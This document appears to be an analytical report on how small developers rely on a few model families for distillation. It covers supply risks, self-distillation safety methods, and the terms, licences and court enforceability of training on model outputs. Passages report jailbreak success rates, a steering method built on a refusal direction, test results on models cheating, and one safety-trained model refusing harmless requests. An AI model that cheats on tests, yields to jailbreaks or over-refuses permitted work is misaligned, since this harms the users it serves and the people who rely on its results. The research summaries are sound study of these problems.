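For Lambert and Brand's February figures, Qwen's share alone contributes 0.48 to the sum, so the effective number can't be higher than 2.1. Including Llama's 11% brings it to somewhere between 1.9 and 2.05, however the other families divided the remaining 20%. The other counts give slightly higher results:

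| Count | Shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| New derivatives, February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Llama 11%, all others 20% | About 2 |
| Total derivatives of three companies' models, August 2026 | Qwen 52%, Google 28%, Meta 20% | 2.6 |
| Downloads of the ten most popular models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, May 2026 | Qwen 45%, Llama 41%, Mistral 14% | 2.6 |

The second and third rows leave out smaller suppliers, so the true numbers are a little higher. The third row, calculated from Lambert and Brand's download list, is the most relevant to the six-person health team, whose assistant has 8 billion parameters. Three companies made all ten of the most popular models in that size range. The team builds on Apertus, which isn't one of the ten, so it already relies on a less common source.

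Broader counts look less concentrated. Longpre and colleagues attributed only 14% of recent downloads to DeepSeek and Qwen, but they included image and speech models and credited many downloads to groups that repackage other people's work.

These calculations also treat the sources as independent, but often they aren't. Semafor notes that many open Chinese models used American models for distillation. If the third teacher in the example had learned mainly from the first, it would be fairer to combine their shares, which would make the split 70/30 and the effective number 1.7. Nobody can make this correction for the real market, because the necessary training recipes are secret. Nor is there any count of borrowed answers and judgements, since a model trained on Qwen's text doesn't have to be labelled as such.

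### How supply can fail

With so few sources, one decision by a company or government can affect thousands of projects. The harm to the health team depends mostly on whether the team used the supplier once or needs it every day.

Owners regularly retire closed models. In January 2024, OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, which generated the 52,000 answers used to train Alpaca. Developers can still train on those answers but can't generate more with that model. If the health team's teacher were retired, the team would keep its stored answers and its student, but it couldn't add examples in the same style when, say, a new vaccine came into use. If the retired model had also been grading the student, the team couldn't directly compare the old scores with those from a new judge. Before a planned retirement, the team should have both judges grade the same set of answers.

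A cut-off can come with less warning. Rai's example of export controls is a brief ban in summer 2026 that stopped overseas access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A suspended account would have much the same effect on a single customer. The team could carry on with DPO if it had already collected its preference pairs, but would have to stop halfway if it was using the closed model as a live grader during reinforcement learning. The most serious loss would be a safety filter that runs on the supplier's service, like the one in the Alpaca demonstration, because the team would have to take its assistant offline or let it answer patients unscreened. A guard model on the team's own computers avoids this problem, which may justify its cost.

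Price rises are easier to survive. Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens in the autumn, and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $4.40. The 40 million tokens of answers in the team's plan would cost $2,000 from Claude Fable 5 or $176 from GLM-5.2, so the team could afford even a doubled price for a single collection. A doubling would be harder to afford if the team paid for a judge or filter on every conversation. With an open-weight model, the team can also change hosting companies or run the model itself.

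A new licence usually applies to the next version. A team can keep using its current copy if that copy's licence can't be revoked, as with Apache 2.0, but it may miss later improvements.

Open releases can also slow down or stop. Llama's history suggests the effects take years to appear. Meta released few models in the year after Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and Llama's share of new derivatives shrank. Yet Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from July 2024, was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, with 152 million downloads. If Apertus stopped, the team would keep the weights and could train them further indefinitely, but it would miss out on better coverage of its language, newer medical knowledge and fixes for jailbreaks that other people discover. If it switched to another model family, it could carry over only its stored text.

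A halt to Qwen, or a ban on using it, would affect far more developers at once. According to Interconnects, the Chinese open-weight models have no immediate substitute. It estimates that building widely adopted replacements would take at least six months.

A laboratory might also keep its strongest models for internal use and never release them, for example because it considered them unsafe. The health team would lose nothing it already has. It might not lose a good teacher either, since very strong models are often poor teachers for small students, and a model that its own developers don't trust would be an odd reference for good conduct. The team would lose indirectly, because public models would stop benefiting from the newest alignment work and the open developers that learn from them would have less to copy. According to 凤凰网, leading open models currently match closed ones on ability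 benchmarks after two to five months. But open models did badly in Gray Swan's tests of cheating, so a developer that had to switch to them might be able to replace a closed teacher's skill sooner than its honesty.

### A model as its own teacher

The simplest way for developers to guard against losing a teacher model is to use a training method that doesn't need a separate one. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (May 2026) tested OPSA, a method in which a model learns caution from a copy of itself. The copy has the same weights but also sees a safety prompt that the model being trained doesn't.

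OPSA is a form of on-policy distillation in which the frozen copy scores the student's answers. For harmless requests, the copy gets a different prompt that encourages helpful answers, so that the student doesn't learn to refuse everything. After training, the student should behave as if it had the safety prompt. Most of the correction falls on the first ten or so tokens, where a model typically commits to answering by starting with "Sure" or "Here".

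The method depends on finding a prompt that changes the model's behaviour. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidates and measured each one's "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful requests for which adding the prompt turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained with three prompts whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. On each of three models, prompts with higher flip rates produced less harmful students.

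The table compares OPSA with two alternatives that used requests from the same collection. In the first, the student trained on answers from an outside teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. In the second, called ThinkSafe, the student trained on its own answers, written with a safety prompt. Each cell gives a safety score and then an average for mathematics, science and programming, both out of 100. The safety score counts harmful answers and needless refusals as failures.

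| Student | Before | Outside teacher | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 59.8 / 51.7 | 71.0 / 39.1 | 82.7 / 44.3 | 88.2 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.4 / 71.4 | 75.2 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 67.8 | 92.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.3 / 84.0 | 79.3 / 84.3 | 96.1 / 83.3 | 96.4 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 55.8 / 61.2 | 68.3 / 59.8 | 69.2 / 57.6 | 78.1 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 67.0 / 73.0 | 78.9 / 69.5 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 93.1 / 71.8 |

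On average, OPSA scored 15 points higher for safety than training with the outside teacher. ThinkSafe scored 11 points higher, so most of OPSA's advantage came from using the student's own answers, and the rest from scoring them token by token.

This is good evidence that a small developer can do without an outside teacher for caution. It's weaker evidence that outside teachers are worse in general, because Fu and colleagues tried only one. That teacher seems to have been a poor choice, since its answers left Qwen3 8B less safe than before. Shi and colleagues, who gave their teacher a written policy for each type of harm, got much better results from outside answers, though on different models and tests.

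OPSA also has weaknesses. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student refused 21% of one set of harmless requests, none of which it had refused before. Attacks that forced the first words of an answer always failed on the two larger Qwen students. But for 62% of the harmful tasks, at least one jailbreak from a large human-written collection worked on Qwen3 8B, compared with 91% for ThinkSafe. Against an attacker model that kept revising its prompts, ThinkSafe did better than OPSA on three of the five students.

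### Building a teacher by steering

*SafeSteer*, from June 2026, does without the safety prompt. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, compared a model's internal states on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, and extracted a "refusal direction" d. They then made a teacher by adding this direction to the model's internal state h at one layer:

```
h_teacher = h + d
```

The resulting teacher refuses everything, including requests for recipes, so a student that copied it fully would be useless. Li and colleagues therefore identified the 50 tokens whose probabilities the steering raised most consistently. The student wrote answers to 100 harmful requests, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's using a loss that covered only those 50 tokens.

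| Student | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Average ability score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

The first column of results averages seven tests. Of the six methods compared, SafeSteer gave the safest results on both Qwen models, with almost no loss of ability, but it improved Llama's safety much less. Another method, MoCAN, reduced Llama 3.2 3B's harmful answers to 2.7% but also lowered its ability score to 57.8. All four models already refused over 94% of these requests, so the experiment tests how well the methods improve models that are already cautious. The seven tests contain no harmless requests that sound alarming, and a developer using a teacher that refuses everything should add some.

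### What self-teaching still borrows

Both methods depend on a model's earlier training. Fu and colleagues used models that Alibaba and DeepSeek had already post-trained, and Li and colleagues used finished assistants from Alibaba and Meta. A safety prompt works because the model has already learned to recognise a dangerous request and what a refusal looks like. The refusal direction also comes from earlier training. Fu and colleagues describe their method as activating safe behaviour that is latent in the model. The R1-Distill students had already been taught by another model, R1.

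Both methods also depend on outside sources in smaller ways. They need requests that have already been sorted into harmful and harmless. Li and colleagues took some of their harmless instructions from Alpaca, a dataset generated with text-davinci-003, so a model retired more than two years earlier contributed to a 2026 safety method. Both groups used Meta's Llama Guard models to judge most of the results. A self-taught Qwen model doesn't need another model's answers, but it still depends on Qwen's developer for its weights, so self-teaching does not increase the effective number of model families.

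The kind of dependence changes, because no supplier can withdraw alignment work that is already in a downloaded file. The health team could apply either method to the aligned version of Apertus 8B without asking permission or paying for answers. Fu and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter student models on four A100 chips. The team couldn't expect the model to teach itself medical facts or regional-language words it had never learned, so the team would still need outside text or a clinician for those.

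A small test would show whether the team needs an outside teacher for caution. The team could ask Apertus 100 dangerous health questions, first without its written norms in the prompt and then with them. Suppose the model gives 20 unsafe answers the first time and the norms correct 15 of them. The flip rate across all 100 questions is only 15%, but the norms have fixed three-quarters of the failures, so self-teaching would probably work well. If the norms correct only two, the model has little hidden caution, and the team should look for another teacher while it still has a choice.

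## What terms of use and licences allow

Whether a team may copy a teacher depends on the terms its owner sets. Closed models have a contract that customers accept when they open an account, and open-weight models have a licence that comes with the files. Several of these licences became looser in 2025 and 2026, but the contracts barely changed. The contracts are strictest about training an assistant on a closed model's answers, which is what the health team would most like to do.

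### OpenAI

OpenAI's customers own the output they receive, but the May 2025 text of its Services Agreement, the contract for businesses and developers, bars them from using it to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". Output means anything the service returns, so the rule covers labels and scores as well as written answers.

The agreement defines a "Permitted Exception" with two parts:

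- Customers may develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided they don't distribute those models or make them commercially available to anyone else.
- Customers may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's services. The health team could teach its norms to a GPT model this way, but it wouldn't receive the weights.

The wording has been stable. OpenAI's August 2023 terms had almost the same exception (OpenAI, 2023). The current public agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI kept both the ban and the exception in a US government version approved on 30 April 2026.

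OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) overrides the agreement where the two conflict. The version of 13 November adds no rule about training on output, but it states that the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. It also withdraws OpenAI's protection against copyright claims if a customer transforms the output or combines it with other companies' products. Training a student model on the output might well count as either.

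People with a personal ChatGPT account have fewer rights. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Europe Terms of Use* both ban competing models, with no exception for classifiers, and ban collecting output automatically. The team would therefore need a business account even for a use that OpenAI permits.

### Anthropic

Anthropic restricts training in several documents that are not fully consistent. Its Commercial Terms, in force since 17 June 2025, cover developers who pay for access to Claude. ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products* quotes the main clause, which forbids customers to use Claude to build "a competing product or service" or to train rival AI models without Anthropic's express approval. Customers also may not help anyone else try to do so.

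Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes further and forbids using outputs to train "an AI model" without prior authorisation, without limiting the ban to competing models. Read literally, it covers even a small program that sorts clinic letters. The current version is effective from 12 November 2026, but ConductAtlas doesn't mention this clause in its account of what changed, so it is probably older.

A help page, Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, is more generous. It allows customers to train models that don't compete with Anthropic's, and gives these examples:

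| Permitted | Prohibited |
|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | General-purpose chatbots |
| Content categorisation | Models for open-ended text generation |
| Summarisation | "Using Outputs as training targets" |
| Information extraction | Reverse engineering of training methods |
| Semantic search | |
| Anomaly detection | |

The third prohibition is puzzling because, in machine learning, a training target is whatever the model learns to produce. For a classifier, that means the labels, so on this reading Anthropic prohibits the normal way of building the tools it permits. It probably means to prohibit training models to reproduce Claude's prose, but that would cast doubt on summarisation tools, which it permits. It is also unclear how much weight a help page carries when the Usage Policy is stricter.

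Anthropic's safety reason is that a model trained on Claude's outputs won't have Claude's safety measures, and Anthropic can't monitor how people use it. Its commercial reason is that customers would be using Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors. The commercial reason fits the two lists better, because a faulty content filter can also do harm but doesn't take chatbot customers away from Anthropic. For small developers, the ban on training with Claude's answers can also work against safety. Student models can learn caution from a teacher model's safety examples, and the ban stops the health team from copying Claude's caution this way.

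Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover personal accounts, forbid developing competing products, "including to develop or train" any AI model. The wording leaves unclear whether the ban covers only competing models or counts every trained model as a competitor. Anthropic also transfers its rights in the output only to users who comply with the terms, whereas OpenAI's business agreement has no such condition.

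### Google, xAI and Amazon Bedrock

Google's terms for the Gemini API forbid developing models that compete with its services, such as the Gemini API and Google AI Studio. Both are tools for developers, so Google's wording is perhaps the easiest for a patient-facing health assistant to satisfy. xAI's business terms also restrict competitors' use of its output.

Amazon Bedrock sells access to models from many companies, generally under each company's own terms. Buying Claude there wouldn't exempt the team from Anthropic's Usage Policy, which also applies to customers of cloud providers and resellers.

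### What "compete" covers

OpenAI's agreement defines many terms, but not "compete". ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic's Commercial Terms don't define "competing product or service" either. Whether the health team's assistant counts as competing could depend on how one reads the word.

On a narrow reading, a model competes only if customers might choose it instead of the laboratory's product. A local health assistant for parents probably wouldn't compete, since few parents would cancel a ChatGPT subscription to use it. On a broad reading, a model competes if it does something the laboratory also sells. The assistant would then compete, because ChatGPT answers health questions and OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians.

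OpenAI's exception for classifiers supports the broad reading of "compete". If the word covered only rival chatbots, OpenAI would have had no reason to exempt classifiers that customers use only internally. But lawyers sometimes add exceptions out of caution, so this is only weak evidence.

Some possible defences are weaker than they look:

- The assistant is free. The ban doesn't mention money, and a free product can draw users away from a paid one.
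- The project is academic. OpenAI makes no exception for research, though a model that appears only in a paper is hard to describe as competing with anything.
- OpenAI doesn't operate in the team's country. Customers may not use the service outside the countries OpenAI supports, so the team couldn't have collected the answers legitimately in the first place.
- OpenAI has no product in the team's language. It could launch one next year, and the agreement doesn't specify whether competition counts from the day of collection, training or release.

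"Develop" is also vague. Training on GPT's answers is clearly development. Using GPT only to grade a finished assistant is less clearly so, but a team will normally use the grades to decide what to fix, which is arguably development too.

A small developer can avoid these problems by getting permission. Anthropic's documents provide for authorisation, and OpenAI could grant an exception in the order form, which takes priority over the standard text of its agreement. A six-person team may have trouble getting an answer from either company, but written permission would be safer than relying on any interpretation of "compete".

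### Open-weight licences

Open-weight licences rarely prohibit training on a model's answers. They differ in what they require when a developer shares the result.

| Model and licence | Sharing a student trained on its answers | Sharing a fine-tuned copy of its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and later Llama models: Meta's community licence | The student's name must begin with "Llama" | The same naming rule, a "Built with Llama" label, a copy of the licence, a notice and Meta's use policy |
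| Gemma 1 to 3: Google's Gemma terms | Google treats the student as a derivative, so its terms and use restrictions apply | A copy of the terms, a notice, marks on changed files and the use restrictions |
| Gemma 4, Qwen3, gpt-oss, Olmo 3, Apertus: Apache 2.0 | No conditions | A copy of the licence, existing notices and marks on changed files |
| DeepSeek R1: MIT | No conditions; DeepSeek expressly allows distillation | The copyright notice and licence text |
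| Any model released under OpenMDW | No conditions; the licence expressly leaves outputs free | A copy of the licence and existing notices |

Meta's licences up to and including Llama 3, released in April 2024, forbade using Llama's output to improve any other large language model. The Llama 3.1 licence of July 2024 replaced the ban with the naming rule. If the health team trained Apertus on Llama's answers and published the result, its name would have to start with "Llama", even though none of the weights came from Meta. Not everyone follows the rule. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is built on Llama's weights, has "Llama" in the middle of its name. Meta doesn't specify whether a model trained only on Llama's answers is also a derivative work.

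Google's terms for Gemma 1 to 3 define a derivative to include any model trained on Gemma's synthetic data "to perform similarly to Gemma". A team that used a few thousand Gemma answers to improve its assistant's refusals could argue that its aim was narrower than making a similar model. If it lost that argument, it would have to pass Google's use restrictions on to everyone who received the assistant. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in 2026, but the earlier models remain under their original terms.

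DeepSeek made a similar change. Its original V3 licence, from December 2024, contained use restrictions and defined derivatives to include models trained on V3's synthetic data. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, with a one-paragraph usage policy that mainly asks users to obey the law. Anyone may therefore use gpt-oss's answers, but not GPT-6.2 Astra's, to train a rival to ChatGPT.

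Licence terms can vary within one model family. Alibaba released most Qwen2.5 models under Apache 2.0 but limited the 3-billion-parameter version to non-commercial use. Shi and colleagues used that version as one of the student models in their jailbreak experiments, so a company couldn't simply copy their setup and sell the result. For the 72-billion-parameter version, Alibaba required anyone who distributed a model trained on its output to credit Qwen in the documentation.

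Apache 2.0 was written for software and doesn't mention model output. People may train on the output because nothing in the licence prevents it. OpenMDW, a licence for models that the Linux Foundation published in 2025, covers weights, code, data and documentation together and places no restrictions on outputs. A user who sues over alleged infringement by the released materials loses the licence.

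Permissively licensed models can also come with advice that isn't a licence condition. Apertus's developers recommend checking every six months for a filter that removes personal data from the model's output. A health team would have good reason to follow this advice.

### How limits travel with a dataset

A developer can end up training on a closed service's answers without ever opening an account, because other people publish them. The Stanford team released Alpaca's 52,000 answers under a non-commercial licence, and ruled out commercial use of the model partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited competing models. Ai2 warned on the Tülu 3 page that the model's training data contained output from other companies' models, and listed the Gemma terms and the Qwen licence as additional terms.

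Other datasets have more permissive licences than their contents might suggest. Ai2 released Dolci under ODC-BY, which requires only attribution, although GPT-4.1 wrote or judged part of it. Ai2 can license only its own rights in the collection, so anyone who has agreed to OpenAI's terms is still bound by them.

Whether a later user has made such a promise depends on the contract. OpenAI's agreement binds the customer and the people who use the customer's account or applications. A stranger who downloads the dataset hasn't agreed to it. Even a downloader who is an OpenAI customer may be free to train a competing model on the dataset, because the agreement defines output as what the service returns for that customer's own input and excludes responses generated for other users. Read literally, the ban on competing models doesn't cover answers that somebody else collected.

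Anthropic's documents are less clear on this point. The Commercial Terms restrict the purposes for which customers may "access the Services", and downloading a dataset of Claude's answers from Hugging Face isn't access to Claude. The Usage Policy refers to "outputs", which could include answers that other people collected. The publisher of such a dataset runs a greater risk of breaching the terms, because offering Claude's answers as training data looks a lot like supporting a third party's attempt to build a competitor.

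OpenAI's list of the parts of its agreement that continue after an account closes doesn't include the section with the training ban. A former customer might argue that it can now train on the answers it kept, but OpenAI could reply that the customer collected them under the ban. The health team shouldn't build a product on that argument, and it should record the model, account and version of the terms for every batch of data it collects.

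### Four designs for the health team

The team could first build a guard model from a closed model's labels. It might send 20,000 invented patient messages to GPT, ask which are dangerous, and train a small classifier on the replies. OpenAI's exception fits this design as long as the classifier stays on the team's server. If clinics pay for an assistant that contains the classifier, somebody could argue that the team has made it commercially available. Giving the weights to another clinic, even for free, would certainly take the classifier outside the exception. The team would then have to argue that its guard doesn't compete with OpenAI's moderation service. Anthropic's help page seems to allow the same design as content categorisation, but the Usage Policy requires authorisation, so the team should get that authorisation in writing.

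A reward model is a harder case because its purpose is to train a chatbot. It scores answers, so it may count as a model that classifies data, and the team would have no reason to distribute it. OpenAI's exception covers building the reward model, but OpenAI doesn't specify what the team may do with it afterwards. If the chatbot competes with OpenAI, training it with a reward model built from GPT's labels looks like an indirect way of doing what the ban prohibits.

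The second design, an assistant trained on a closed model's answers, is the most likely to break the rules. Anthropic prohibits it without permission because the assistant generates open-ended text. OpenAI's exception doesn't cover it, so the team would have to argue that the assistant doesn't "compete" with OpenAI, which is risky because OpenAI has health products. OpenAI's agreement limits most claims to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, which might be only $400 for the team's answers. But that limit doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, and a team that had read the ban and trained the assistant anyway could be accused of it. OpenAI may also suspend the account. It is unclear whether a court would enforce the ban.

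In the third design, the team trains its assistant on answers from a permissively licensed "teacher" model such as Qwen3, DeepSeek R1 or gpt-oss. The team may publish or sell the assistant under whatever terms it likes, subject to the licence of its own base model. It should run the teacher itself or read the hosting company's terms, because a host can add restrictions beyond those in the model's licence. The teacher may itself have been trained on a closed model's output, as several such models probably were. The team usually can't find out whether this happened, and it has no agreement with the closed model's owner.

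The fourth design is a fine-tune of open weights. With Apertus 8B, the team has to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files it changed, but only if it gives the weights to somebody else. With Llama, it would also have to display "Built with Llama", even if it only ran the assistant as a service. Meta's use policy forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine, so the team would need to ensure that the assistant gives health information and not medical advice. If the team adds a weight difference from another model, that model's licence also applies.

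When a project combines these designs, the strictest terms determine what the developer may do. A team that fine-tunes an Apertus model on 50,000 of Claude's answers has an Apache 2.0 licence for the model's weights but has still broken its contract with Anthropic.

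## Whether a court would enforce the limits

Suppose the health team trains its assistant on 50,000 of GPT's answers despite OpenAI's ban, then publishes the result. OpenAI could close the team's account the same day, but it is much less certain that OpenAI could win in court.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, examined the legal claims a model's owner could bring in the United States. They concluded that bans on training competing models are the terms least likely to be enforced, mainly because the companies probably don't own the text they are trying to control. Their survey of the case law ends in early 2025. They also think these bans are bad policy, which may make them somewhat optimistic that courts would reject the bans where the law is unsettled.

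When they wrote, no model owner had asked a court for damages or an order to enforce such terms, and no laboratory appears to have sued anyone for distilling its model since. OpenAI publicly accused the Chinese company Moonshot of large-scale distillation in September 2026, but not in a lawsuit (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### Copyright in answers and weights

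Copyright would suit OpenAI best because it binds even people who never agreed to any terms, but a claim over GPT's answers would almost certainly fail. US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office refuses to register text that a machine produced without creative input from a person, and it compares a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. If anyone has a copyright in an answer, it is more likely to be the user who wrote the prompt than OpenAI, which assigns its rights in the answer to the user anyway. If an answer contained a memorised passage from a medical textbook, the copyright in that passage would belong to the book's publisher or author.

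Copyright in weights matters if the team fine-tunes Llama and ignores Meta's naming rule. Meta could point out that courts protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled software is a translation of code that programmers wrote, whereas nobody chooses the individual values of a model's weights. Weights are also functional, and the Copyright Act doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation. An owner could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. That would be awkward for a laboratory, because authors suing the laboratories also argue that models contain the works they trained on. The claim over weights is probably weak too, though less clearly so than the claim over answers.

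If copyright does not protect model weights, a developer cannot enforce an open-weight licence in the usual way, by threatening to withdraw permission to copy. Meta would have to rely on contract to enforce its Llama licence. People who download Llama from Meta's page must click to accept the licence, but those who find a re-uploaded copy may not have agreed to anything. Meta sent takedown notices when the first Llama weights leaked in 2023, but according to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

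### Breach of contract

OpenAI's contract claim is more promising because the team agreed to the terms. US courts usually enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but usually don't enforce terms that were only posted on a website. A team that opened a business account to collect 50,000 answers would have trouble denying that it had a contract. The result can be different for someone without an account. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), Meta lost a contract claim against a company that had scraped public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in.

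OpenAI would also have to show what the breach cost it. The team paid for every answer, and few of its users would otherwise have bought a ChatGPT subscription. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be hard to prove. An order to stop distributing the assistant would probably hurt the team more than damages would.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

The team's best defence is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contracts are mostly a matter of state law, and the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Federal appeals courts, each of which covers a region, disagree about whether this applies to a contract that restricts copying:

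- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract binds only the parties to it, so it isn't equivalent to copyright. Many courts have followed this decision.
- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit, based in New York, rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius didn't own the lyrics, but it accused Google of breaching its terms by copying the transcriptions. The court treated this as an attempt to control copying, which is the job of copyright law.
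- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California trial judge, William Alsup, asked more broadly whether enforcing the terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. X wanted to stop a company from scraping its users' public posts. Alsup found that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system", which would take away other people's right to fair use.

Henderson and Lemley consider the Genius case almost identical to distillation, since both involve a company using its terms to control the copying of text it doesn't own. On that view, OpenAI's ban would probably fail in New York and might well survive in Chicago. The answer is unclear in California, where OpenAI is based, because Alsup's opinion favours the team but other judges don't have to follow a trial court.

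Even Alsup distinguished mass terms from a contract that two sophisticated companies negotiate. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* describes a current dispute over a negotiated contract. The legal publisher Fastcase licensed data to Alexi, then sued for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets after Alexi used the data for generative AI. The health team's standard online agreement is closer to mass terms. Courts are also more willing to enforce a promise to pay than a ban on copying, so a laboratory that sold training rights might have a better claim than one that refused to sell them.

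### Computer-access and anti-circumvention law

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, OpenAI could argue that the team "exceeded" its authorised access by using the answers for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court ruled out most of that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that a person entitled to access information doesn't exceed authorised access by misusing it.

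The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. A paying customer doesn't bypass a lock, and the model's answers probably aren't copyrighted. The Copyright Office has also taken the position that getting around a model's trained refusals doesn't count as circumvention.

An older claim, trespass to chattels, covers interference with someone's equipment. In California, the owner has to show that the interference damaged the equipment or impaired its use. Ordinary requests wouldn't do either, even 50,000 of them, but very heavy scraping might. In November 2024, Judge Alsup let X proceed with an amended claim that scraping had caused server failures. None of these three routes is likely to work against a customer who used the service normally under its own name.

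### Trade secrets and deception

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. US law lets people discover a secret by reverse engineering, for example by taking apart a machine they have bought. Studying a model through its answers seems similar.

The law firm Beck Reed Riden's article *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* gives the laboratories' best counter-argument. The version on Mondaq describes the secret as everything the model has learned, which the owner offers only through controlled access. On this theory, the owner never sold the model, so a copier is extracting something the owner deliberately held back. But OpenAI deliberately delivers every answer to a customer, who may show it to anyone. If the laboratory relies on its terms to rule out reverse engineering, those terms must be enforceable, which raises the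 preemption problem again.

These claims get stronger when a developer obtains access by deception. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that a developer's legal risk depends on how it acquired the answers and which terms it accepted. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If that is true, Anthropic could allege trade-secret misappropriation as well as breach of contract, because US trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. Anthropic would still have to show that the answers contained a secret.

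Hacking law also becomes more relevant. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the appeals court that covers California held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Henderson and Lemley, who are sceptical of almost every other claim, accept that claims over bypassing a login are better tested. The health team would therefore be in a much worse position if it opened ten more accounts under false names after OpenAI closed its original one.

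The closest thing to a test case is OpenEvidence's February 2025 lawsuit against Pathway Medical, a competing medical AI company. RIIPL, an institute at Rutgers University, summarises the allegation as misappropriating trade secrets by extracting data from a generative AI. DRI's *Defending the Algorithm* (2026) places the case in the first wave of AI litigation. Even a win for OpenEvidence wouldn't settle the health team's case, because extracting confidential material from a product is different from training a student model on the product's ordinary answers.

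### Competition law

Competition law would mostly help the team as a defence, because it rarely forces a company to serve a rival. When the data company hiQ argued that LinkedIn had to give it access to public profiles, a court rejected the antitrust part of its case. But OpenAI serves almost everyone on the condition that they don't build a competing model, and courts are more suspicious of such conditions than of simple refusals. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a judge refused to dismiss a complaint that LinkedIn had given better data access to companies that agreed not to compete with it.

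If OpenAI sued for copyright infringement, the team could also argue copyright misuse. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court applied this doctrine to a software licence that barred customers from developing competing products for 99 years.

Henderson and Lemley note that California voids non-compete agreements, but that rule gives the team limited help. Since *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), California courts have judged restraints between businesses by their effects on competition rather than voiding them automatically. Proving those effects usually takes economic experts, whom a six-person team can't afford.

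### Signing the terms and downloading a dataset

Suppose the team publishes its 50,000 answers and a university group downloads them to train its own assistant. OpenAI's agreement covers the team's use of those answers but not the group's. Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions against later owners of a physical object or a copy of a program. But OpenAI disclaims ownership of its answers, so it has no property to attach such a restriction to.

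The ban could therefore be enforceable and still not stop a competitor. Even OpenAI's claim against the team might be hard to win, because AI companies generally let customers share answers. The damages would probably be far less than the value of the models that others went on to train.

The university group's position is much weaker if it asked the team to collect the answers. The legal start-up ROSS Intelligence tried something similar after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence to use Westlaw, a legal research service. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, ROSS used another company, LegalEase, to get around the refusal. Thomson Reuters then sued ROSS for copyright infringement and for tortious interference, which can include inducing someone else to break a contract. Trade-secret law can also apply to people who know that someone else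 obtained the material improperly. A developer who finds an old public dataset such as Alpaca's has much less to fear from OpenAI than a developer who commissions a new dataset.

### European law

The team's best defence, preemption, is an American doctrine, so it would not be available if a European court heard the case under European law. A contractual ban may therefore be easier to enforce in Europe than in New York.

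Trade-secret claims look no easier. In *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on the intellectual-property blog IPKat, Jenkins (2026) explains that EU and UK law treat information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. She doubts that answers available to thousands of users can qualify. Recital 16 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive also allows some reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products unless a contract restricts it. The health team accepted a ban when it opened its account, so someone who only downloaded the team's dataset would have a better claim to this permission.

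Jenkins calls it debatable whether EU law would treat the laboratories' terms as unfair. The main EU directive on unfair terms protects consumers, so it would do little for a company with a business account. She also suggests that regulators look more closely at restrictions imposed by providers with significant market power. But she is mainly concerned with access for outside software tools, and it isn't clear that the same reasoning would give anyone a right to train on the models' answers.

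### The laboratories' own use of other people's text

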